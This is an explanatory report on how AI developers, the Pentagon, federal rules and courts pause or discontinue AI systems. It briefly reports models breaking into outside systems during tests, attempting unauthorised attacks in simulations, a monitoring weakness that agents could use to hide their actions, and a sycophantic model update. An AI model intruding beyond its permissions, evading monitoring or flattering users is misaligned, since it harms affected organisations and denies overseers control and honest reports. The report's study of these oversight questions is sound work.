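Decisions about release go through more steps. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) states that the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, "may" review these decisions. They are overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

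Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, the advisory group makes recommendations and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board can reverse the decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permitted it. OpenAI did not name the people who decided on the pauses in its posts of 18 August and 1 September, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was involved.

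It is also unclear how many expert staff the advisers can draw on. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the team in the same month as the Hugging Face attack.

Well before these incidents, in March 2025, OpenAI's former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, argued that the company leaned towards releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI now says it requires safety cases, which are documented, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its handling of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the newer standard, because poor test results were enough to stop the launch.

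### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its later pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company matches its safeguards to the abilities of its models. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded the company's means of controlling them. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world might end up less safe. It left open the possibility of pausing when it had a significant lead over competitors.

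In June, Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, but indicated that it would not do so alone. It said any slowdown would need worldwide coordination so that the "least cautious" developers did not catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

Anthropic paused some work on its own. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. On 31 August it said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the initial training of its next major model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights from theft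 and to improve its models' alignment, or how well their behaviour matches human intentions. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He has a point, and the delay is evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause alone. But a delay that Anthropic chose gives outsiders less protection than a commitment to delay. Under the old pledge, outsiders could have asked whether the condition for a pause had been met and accused the company of breaking its word if it didn't pause. Now Anthropic mostly decides for itself when a pause is worthwhile.

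Before February, Anthropic's policy gave the main decisions to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to proceed, they had to share that decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose directors. As at OpenAI, management decided, and people with less of a stake in the business could look at the result.

### Whether developers stop products that customers pay for

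All of OpenAI's pauses in the table affected training, internal use or an unreleased model. Work on customer-facing products continued through the August pause, according to Fortune (2026). In October OpenAI said it was restarting training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, and it had announced no interruption for customers. Anthropic's pauses followed the same pattern, and in June the company kept Fable 5 running until the government ordered otherwise.

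OpenAI may have paused training but kept ChatGPT running because a training pause doesn't cut off paying customers. Another possible reason is that the trouble arose in research, where OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to every run that used tools. OpenAI says that, based on later tests, the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. If that is true, pausing research was the right response and there was little reason to take ChatGPT offline as well.

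Separating the two explanations would require a safety concern about a model already on sale, and GPT-6 Astra is the closest case. On 1 September OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". In a simulated test, the older GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to break into surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, and Astra had never tried. Mint reported that by the end of the month the UK's AI Security Institute had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 but announced no suspension of Astra. Keeping Astra on sale was defensible, because the institute attacked no real systems and OpenAI's commercial safeguards may well catch what its tests found, but a company protecting its revenue would have made the same choice.

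Customers can make it hard for a developer to withdraw a model, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. When the company launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, where it had been the main model. Some users had built their working habits around GPT-4o, and others had become emotionally attached to it. They complained loudly, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers could have it back. Businesses could still use GPT-4o through the API throughout this period.

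The episode shows that the harm from a withdrawal, *C* in the earlier rule, can be much greater than a developer expects, and that the developer may learn this only afterwards. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, so it had no danger to weigh against the complaints, and we can't conclude that it would have restored a model it believed to be harmful. It eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with notice.

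Developers have sometimes stopped something that customers were using. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users excessively, and restored the previous version. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, and left the rest of the service running. Both companies acted quickly, and their customers still had a chatbot. A developer can make this kind of stop easily when it has an older version ready or when the fault is limited to one feature.

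Astra's customers face interruptions to individual tasks more often than pauses of the whole model. OpenAI monitors the model's reasoning and actions and automatically stops activity that might be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but tasks sent through the API stop without that option. OpenAI warned before the launch that this would sometimes halt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

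So developers seldom stop whole models that customers pay for, but they stop updates, features and single tasks more often. In no example here did a developer voluntarily take a model offline for safety reasons when customers relied on it and there was no replacement.

### What developers stand to lose and what only they know

OpenAI lost time to its competitors when it paused. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, advertised as more than 30 per cent faster at the same price per unit of text, according to *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's planned stock market listing. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its own listing until the following year, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported.

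Experts told Fortune that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing to investigate the Hugging Face attack. That is a trivial sum relative to OpenAI's valuation. Monitoring is a more serious, continuing burden, at roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it covers. OpenAI also reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Investors and politicians also punish accidents, so a company can have selfish reasons to pause. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. Jain attributed the delay to the test results, and her account is specific enough to be credible. Even so, a pause that reassures officials and takes nothing from current customers is weak evidence of whether the company would switch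 off its main source of income if safety required it.

Developers can also cite safety as a reason not to pause. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other AI. He added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". In November he went further and argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them.

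By then, employees of both companies were telling Axios that some unreleased models might never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarised the options under discussion, including keeping future models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither company has announced a general halt. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the risk, and the Hugging Face attack supports this, since it came from agents that OpenAI was testing.

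Although the developer has these interests, it also has early knowledge of faults and direct control of the model. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer had the model, and its monitors detected the September incident within minutes. No regulator could have acted on either until OpenAI told it. The Commerce Department needed both Amazon's warning and Anthropic's compliance to stop Fable 5.

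But the developer's knowledge also has gaps. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on their pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI's rule for stopping research runs relies on that kind of monitoring, so a run that never triggers an alert will not trigger a pause. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times reported that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

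### Outside checks on the developers

Amodei proposed in September that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, independent specialists who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to the idea, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The METR and Redwood review is good evidence for it, because the reviewers found a flaw in the safeguards by looking inside the company. Embedded evaluators could also check how long the teams took to respond to an alarm.

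Amodei's November proposals for legislation would give regulators the power to stop a model, which evaluators do not get from access alone. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test advanced models, and regulators could block a release if they found the risk unacceptable. They could also block training or use inside the company, the stage at which OpenAI's incidents happened and which a rule about product releases would miss. OpenAI has asked for a more limited change to SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, that would require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing.

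In the meantime, the companies have accepted a weaker arrangement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. OpenAI already had a board committee with power over releases, so the auditor may be the more useful addition there. An auditor with access to the records could establish who ordered the September stop and why it took two and a half hours, but the accord has no legal force, so OpenAI could ignore the findings.

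## The Pentagon's decision to stop using Claude

An organisation that uses an AI system can usually stop using it without anyone's permission. On 27 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Defense Secretary, announced that the Pentagon would stop using Claude because Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on military use. On 5 October, more than seven months later, the Pentagon said it had finished doing so. Hegseth also used government powers to make defence contractors stop using Claude, which an ordinary customer could not have done.

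### Two limits on military use

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress. Claude was the first commercial model of its kind on the military's classified networks. In early March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models there, CBS News reported in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Staff used Claude to analyse intelligence, plan operations and support cyber operations.

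The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over the wording of their contract. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said that today's models are not reliable enough to run such weapons. He also worried that agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

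Pentagon officials answered that the uses Anthropic feared were already prohibited. If so, a clause banning them would have barely restricted the military. But Amodei's example was a lawful practice, so a promise to obey the law would not have ruled it out. The Pentagon could also loosen the ban on autonomous weapons, since its main rules on them are its own policy. In June President Trump told Hegseth to update that policy within 90 days. A contract clause would have bound the Pentagon even if the policy changed.

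The Pentagon had a better argument about control. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), it said the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". A commander can't pause an operation to find out whether a software company approves of it. Amodei replied that the exceptions covered broad areas of use and left operational decisions to the military, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

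The government later told a court otherwise. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government cited a case in which researchers at one agency could not get Claude to answer them, and said Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms of use. So the fear of a refusal at a bad moment had some basis. But Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and they are weak evidence that the company would have cut off a unit in combat.

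Before the talks collapsed, officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Amodei called these threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. Claude could be both dangerous and essential, since a supplier is most dangerous to a customer that cannot do without it. But the threats did conflict in their effects, because the first would have removed Claude from the military while the second would have kept it there.

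### The announcement and the designation

On 27 February Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as Defense, which used it more heavily, six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the phase-out began at the start of a war in which the military was using Claude.

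A supply-chain risk designation bars a supplier from government contracts, or limits its role in them, on security grounds. Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. He used two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713. The second is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), which lets agencies exclude a supplier from main contracts and subcontracts. CBS News reported that the government had never designated an American company before, though it had taken similar action against foreign companies such as China's Huawei.

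Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts. In August a California judge struck down the designation made under the first statute. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation made under the second statute, which was enough on its own for the Pentagon to keep Claude out.

### Seven months of removal

The deadline for removing Claude moved back twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the changes through internal memos, two of them signed by Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer.

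| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth set a six-month limit, which would have ended on 27 August |
| 6 March | Davies gave the military 180 days, until 2 September |
| 2 April | Davies issued a nearly identical memo with a new 180 days, until 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issued its own order to carry out the removal |
| 9 July | The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to report their use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September |
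| 10 September | A senior official was reported as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved |
| 5 October | The Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products |

Davies's April memo omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The California judge had temporarily blocked one of the designations a week earlier, which probably explains both the omission and why the countdown began again. The Air Force wrote its order, which was less than a page long, seven weeks after the memo.

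Much of the delay came from the work Claude was doing. It was built into Maven Smart System, a platform from the data company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise its intelligence. Analysts collected satellite images and drone footage in Maven, then passed the data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. A retired admiral, Mark Montgomery, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day with a human still involved. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported in mid-March that the department needed more than a month just to begin moving its Iran operations to another model.

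Accounts conflict on how much the Pentagon still used Claude in September. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said Palantir's Maven work had moved off Claude months before. But according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven and that staff were using it for intelligence and in operations against Iran as late as the week before the Pentagon's October statement. Michael himself had said that a tenth of the classified work was still to move, so some continued use is likely, but it is unclear which account of Maven is right.

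Davies wrote in March that adversaries could exploit weaknesses in ways that posed "potential catastrophic risks to the warfighter". If she had expected that soon, 180 days would have been far too long to phase Claude out. A slow timetable fits better with a real but not urgent risk, such as a later dispute with the supplier. The harm from stopping, *C* in the earlier rule, was also very great during a war, when no other company's model was ready on the classified networks.

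Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them only for mission-critical work with no viable alternative, and the unit requesting one had to submit a plan to reduce the risk. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that exempted use could continue after the deadline.

Anthropic made the removal easier by offering to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). So the Pentagon relied during a war on the goodwill of a company it had just declared a security risk. Customers of Fable 5 had no transition period in June, when Anthropic had to cut them off within hours of the Commerce Department's letter.

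### What replaced Claude

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. By 1 May the Pentagon had also agreed terms with xAI, Google and six other technology companies for AI on its classified systems. People who spoke to the BBC said some military departments adopted OpenAI's tools more widely over the following months, but a former senior official said there had been concern about moving from Claude to OpenAI and other tools.

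A Pentagon official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in August that the department had recently integrated a Google Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. Removing Claude took 220 days. Adding a model is quicker because staff can connect it to an existing system alongside the old ones. To remove a model, they have to find every tool that uses it, move each one to a replacement and check that the results are still good enough. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed these systems "are not just plug and play".

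The Pentagon's replacement for Claude appears to come with similar limits. In July OpenAI published principles covering its existing defence work, under which its contracts bar mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes this description to OpenAI, and the contracts may be worded more loosely. If the description is accurate, the Pentagon spent seven months replacing one supplier with another that excluded much the same uses. The dispute may then have been more about who interprets the limits, or about Anthropic's public stand, than about the limits themselves.

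The Pentagon may not have stopped all use of Claude, despite its claim to have "ceased the use of Anthropic products". Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026) reported in June that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was using Claude Mythos to deal with software flaws. On 20 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He replied, "Not for sort of war activities", and not for "those things that they refuse to do". His answer describes less than a complete stop and would leave room for defensive cybersecurity.

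Anthropic has asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Michael said in the same interview that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

The financial damage to Anthropic looks small. Its annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and passed $47 billion by May, so it could bear losing a contract worth at most $200 million. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the announcement, which Harris and Cho attribute partly to the dispute. But Anthropic has argued that the government's actions were harming it irreparably, and the larger threat was to its business with other companies.

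### How the order reached contractors

Hegseth claimed broad authority over what other companies could buy, which a normal customer dropping a supplier does not have. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* quotes his order that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the order would have barred a company that made boots for the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

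The Pentagon soon narrowed this to work on defence contracts. Amodei argued that the law allowed nothing wider. The government could not enforce the broader version, but the first announcement still led some defence contractors to stop using Claude, while others waited to see what happened.

The narrower rule is still hard to follow. A contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude, because software companies build on one another's products. The Air Force laboratory asked for every use of Anthropic's products anywhere in its contractors' systems. Breaking Defense noted that making an accurate list could be complicated, even before anyone removed the code. If Anthropic wins its rehearing, some of these companies may have done this work unnecessarily.

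Under contracts with the standard FASCSA clauses, a contractor may have to identify and report where it uses Anthropic's products for government work, directly or through others, and stop using them if the Pentagon tells it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the duty to stop covers work done in performing the contract. Whether it also covers general office work, such as payroll, depends on the case.

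Civilian agencies were also affected. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for the government, removed Anthropic from its AI platform, USAi.gov, and from its list of approved suppliers. The GSA restored the company after the California court blocked the order in March.

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors, and few people would dispute that. A buyer can stop using a product without proving that it is dangerous. But telling other companies what they may use requires a legal basis and evidence, because those companies had no part in the decision. Hegseth both ended the Pentagon's own use of Claude and restricted what other companies could use, which is why a contract dispute ended up in two federal courts.

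### What a deployer needs in order to stop

A small organisation can stop using an AI system much faster than the Pentagon did. Within minutes, the clinic in the earlier example could tell its nurses to write letters by hand or have its software supplier switch the feature off. Keeping the work going afterwards is harder, and most of what that requires has to be in place before anything goes wrong.

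Whether stopping is expensive depends on the contract. A termination clause lets the customer end it. US government agencies can end a contract "for default", when the supplier has failed to do what it promised, or "for convenience", when the agency no longer wants the service. A private customer has only the rights it negotiated. A suspension clause is more useful in an emergency, because the customer can pause its use, and ideally its payments, while somebody investigates. Without one, the customer may have to choose between paying for a system it doesn't trust and ending the contract over a fault that takes a week to fix.

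The customer also needs a replacement, such as another company's model, an older system or trained staff, and has to test it on the real work. Two models often give different answers to the same instructions, so a hospital that has checked one model's summaries of patient records has learned little about another's. Switching is easier if the hospital owns its records, instructions and test cases and can export them in a form that other suppliers can read.

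A tested replacement affects the decision to stop using a system as well as what happens afterward. It makes stopping less harmful, so under the earlier rule it is reasonable to stop on much weaker evidence, which is usually all anybody has on the first day.

Even a well-prepared deployer can protect only the people it serves. When the Pentagon stopped using Claude, the model stayed available to everyone else, which did not matter much because the Pentagon's complaint was about its own operations. But if a hospital finds that a model gives wrong drug doses, switching it off does not protect patients at other hospitals that use it. The first hospital may also have seen only two errors and be unable to tell whether they were flukes. The developer could compare reports from hundreds of customers, if they send them. The EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring deployers of high-risk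 systems to report serious risks as well as suspend use.

### US rules on discontinuing federal AI

Civilian agencies in the United States have a written rule about when to stop using an AI system. It comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their programmes. The memorandum sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which is AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety, even if a human makes the final decision.

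Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices, which include testing a system before use and assessing its likely effects. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" that AI function. The rule applies to the function that relies on AI, so an agency may be able to turn off an automated fraud score and keep the rest of its benefits system running. Agencies must also have a plan for stopping high-impact AI that performs badly, and must stop using it altogether if they cannot adequately reduce the risk.

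An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing if meeting it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid and, where the law allows, publish a summary. The summaries let outsiders see where an agency has kept a system that doesn't meet a requirement. But the agency that depends on the system also decides whether it complies, and the memorandum gives the public no enforceable rights.

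These practices have continued through a change of administration. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace them from years of advocacy through the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights to the Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda. M-25-21 replaced the Biden memorandum but kept the same basic approach.

A companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, requires agencies to write contracts that let them regularly monitor and evaluate a system's performance and risks, according to The National Law Review. M-25-21 also tells agencies to consider terms that prevent lock-in, meaning dependence on a supplier that is hard to leave. Agencies need to see how a system performs to know when to stop using it, and lock-in may prevent them from stopping.

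The standards for when a benefits office must stop using an AI system did not govern the Pentagon's main use of Claude. M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and its minimum practices do not apply to intelligence agencies.

### What buyers have asked for since

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, was his administration's response to the dispute. It requires national security agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that personnel depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence.

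Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that the memorandum "comes from the Anthropic dispute". The memorandum also asks agencies to bring in the newest models from several suppliers quickly. An analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes this as a hedge against any single company becoming a choke point. Using several suppliers looks more useful than a clause forbidding a company to switch off a model, because such a clause cannot make the company keep improving the model or sign the next contract. An agency already running a second model would be less affected if the company stopped doing the first or refused the second.

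The first measure could also make it harder to stop an AI system when there is good reason to. A developer that found a model behaving dangerously and wanted to suspend it everywhere at once would first need the government's approval, at least for the systems the memorandum covers. Requiring approval may be right for a system guiding a military operation, where a sudden shutdown could kill people. It is less obviously right for a system that summarises reports, and both may run on the same model.

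Jessica Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that a policy memorandum was not enough and that she was waiting to see "what that looks like in a clause". Crowell & Moring (2026) expects agencies to turn the policy into contract requirements. Companies bidding for this work may have to promise not to use the control that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

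Officials have also asked cloud companies to make their systems connect more easily, so that the military can move between them. Rand Waldron, a vice-president at Oracle, told Nextgov/FCW that the Pentagon did not want to "go all in on one" model (Defense One, May 2026).

Contractors have also had to become more careful buyers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises companies with government work, inside or outside the United States, to find out where they use Anthropic's models in that work, check their contracts for FASCSA terms and have a few well-informed employees handle dealings with the government about this. A company that has traced its use of models in this way also knows which of its products would fail if any one model went offline, whoever ordered the shutdown.

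## Court cases over AI suspensions

Courts can review an AI suspension that someone else ordered and cancel it if it was unlawful. They can also order a suspension themselves if a person, a company or a public official sues over how an AI system works or how its developer tests it. The main American cases of 2026 were mostly reviews. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's measures against Claude, and Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable 5, sued over the Commerce Department's order. In November, though, California's attorney general asked a court to impose requirements on OpenAI.

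A judge reviewing a suspension decides whether the official had the legal power to order it, followed the required procedure, gave reasons that the evidence supports and respected constitutional rights. Much of this comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which US courts set aside agency decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", meaning badly reasoned. The judge doesn't decide whether the suspension was wise, and may therefore cancel the suspension of a dangerous model because the official had no power to order it, or uphold an unneeded suspension because the official acted reasonably on the information available.

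### The test for a preliminary injunction

A lawsuit can take a year or more, but customers feel a shutdown within hours. The first contest is therefore usually over a preliminary injunction, a court order that forbids or requires an act until the case is decided. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the US Supreme Court said that an applicant must show four things:

1. It is likely to win the case.
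2. It is likely to suffer irreparable harm, which a later judgment could not put right, unless the court acts now.
3. The balance of hardship between the two sides favours it.
4. An injunction would be in the public interest.

The test for a stay, which suspends an official's order while it is being challenged, is almost the same. When the government is the opponent, judges treat the last two parts as one.

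Both sides of a dispute over an AI shutdown can claim irreparable harm. The developer may argue that its customers will move to a competitor and never come back. The government may answer that nobody can recall attack code written by a model once a criminal has copied it. Lost money alone is a weaker claim because a court can often award it later. The federal appeals court in Washington has held since 1985 that a recoverable financial loss is irreparable only if it threatens the existence of the business.

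If both claims are credible, the result depends on who is likely to win and how the judge weighs the two harms. Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, expressed this as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). The judge should grant the injunction if *P* × *H*p is greater than (1 − *P*) × *H*d. *P* is the applicant's probability of winning at trial, *H*p is the harm to the applicant if the judge refuses the injunction, and *H*d is the harm to the other side if the judge grants it.

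Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown would cost a developer $50 million before trial. Officials say there is a one-in-five chance that the model would cause $1 billion of harm if it were switched back on, so the expected harm is $200 million. The developer then needs a better than 80 per cent chance of winning under Posner's formula. If the judge examines the evidence and puts the chance of harm at one in a hundred, the expected harm falls to $10 million and the developer needs only about a 17 per cent chance. Few judges use numbers, and *Winter* still requires the developer to be likely to win. But a judge who accepts the government's estimate of the danger without testing it makes the developer's task much harder, even if the legal basis for the order is weak.

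### Anthropic's two lawsuits

Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, ten days after Hegseth announced the Pentagon's break with the company. It needed two lawsuits because he had designated it under two statutes. Congress gave the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit sole power to review designations under one of them, FASCSA. Anthropic challenged the other designation in a trial court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order to federal agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with the company.

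In overlapping claims, Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its public views, in breach of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. It also argued that the designations were arbitrary and went beyond what the statutes allowed. It said the measures put contracts with private firms in doubt and could cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

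| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling | Days after filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Preliminary injunction for Anthropic | 17 |
| 8 April | Washington | Stay refused, but case speeded up | 30 |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Final ruling for Anthropic on most claims | 171 |
| 25 September | Washington | FASCSA designation upheld, 2–1 | 200 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco gave Anthropic its first relief after 17 days, in a 43-page ruling that criticised the Pentagon. The three judges in Washington refused a stay in four pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. They agreed that Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but found that the balance of hardship favoured the government. Fox News' *Federal appeals court rejects Anthropic bid to block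 Pentagon blacklist* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which they weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during a war.

That comparison somewhat overstated what a stay would have done. The Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude with or without the designation, as Anthropic accepted. A stay would mainly have stopped the Pentagon from using FASCSA to make its contractors drop Claude too.

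### Why the final rulings differ

Lin decided the San Francisco case without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, written after two of the three measures it was meant to support. By August the government had backed away from its main argument, that Anthropic could change Claude after delivery. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

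The remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of how the company had spoken to the press. Lin found that the government's own conduct contradicted this. Like Amodei, she thought the argument was inconsistent with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after the announcement and told Anthropic "we are very close here". She held that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech, that the company should have had a hearing first and that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. She rejected only a separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing. Her injunction against the measures is now permanent.

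Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected that the ruling gave too little weight to the military's needs. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), he argued that a supplier of critical AI cannot both keep control over lawful military uses and expect the military to depend on it. That is a good reason to change suppliers, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but it doesn't justify forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for unrelated work.

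A month later the Washington court upheld the FASCSA designation. Much of the difference between the two rulings comes from the wording of the statutes. The law in Lin's case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will manipulate a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

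Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the military cannot keep using an old version for ever. His argument would apply to almost any AI supplier, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same choice between the Secretary's terms and a designation. She thought the statute covered only deliberate subversion, not a supplier openly enforcing limits in its contract.

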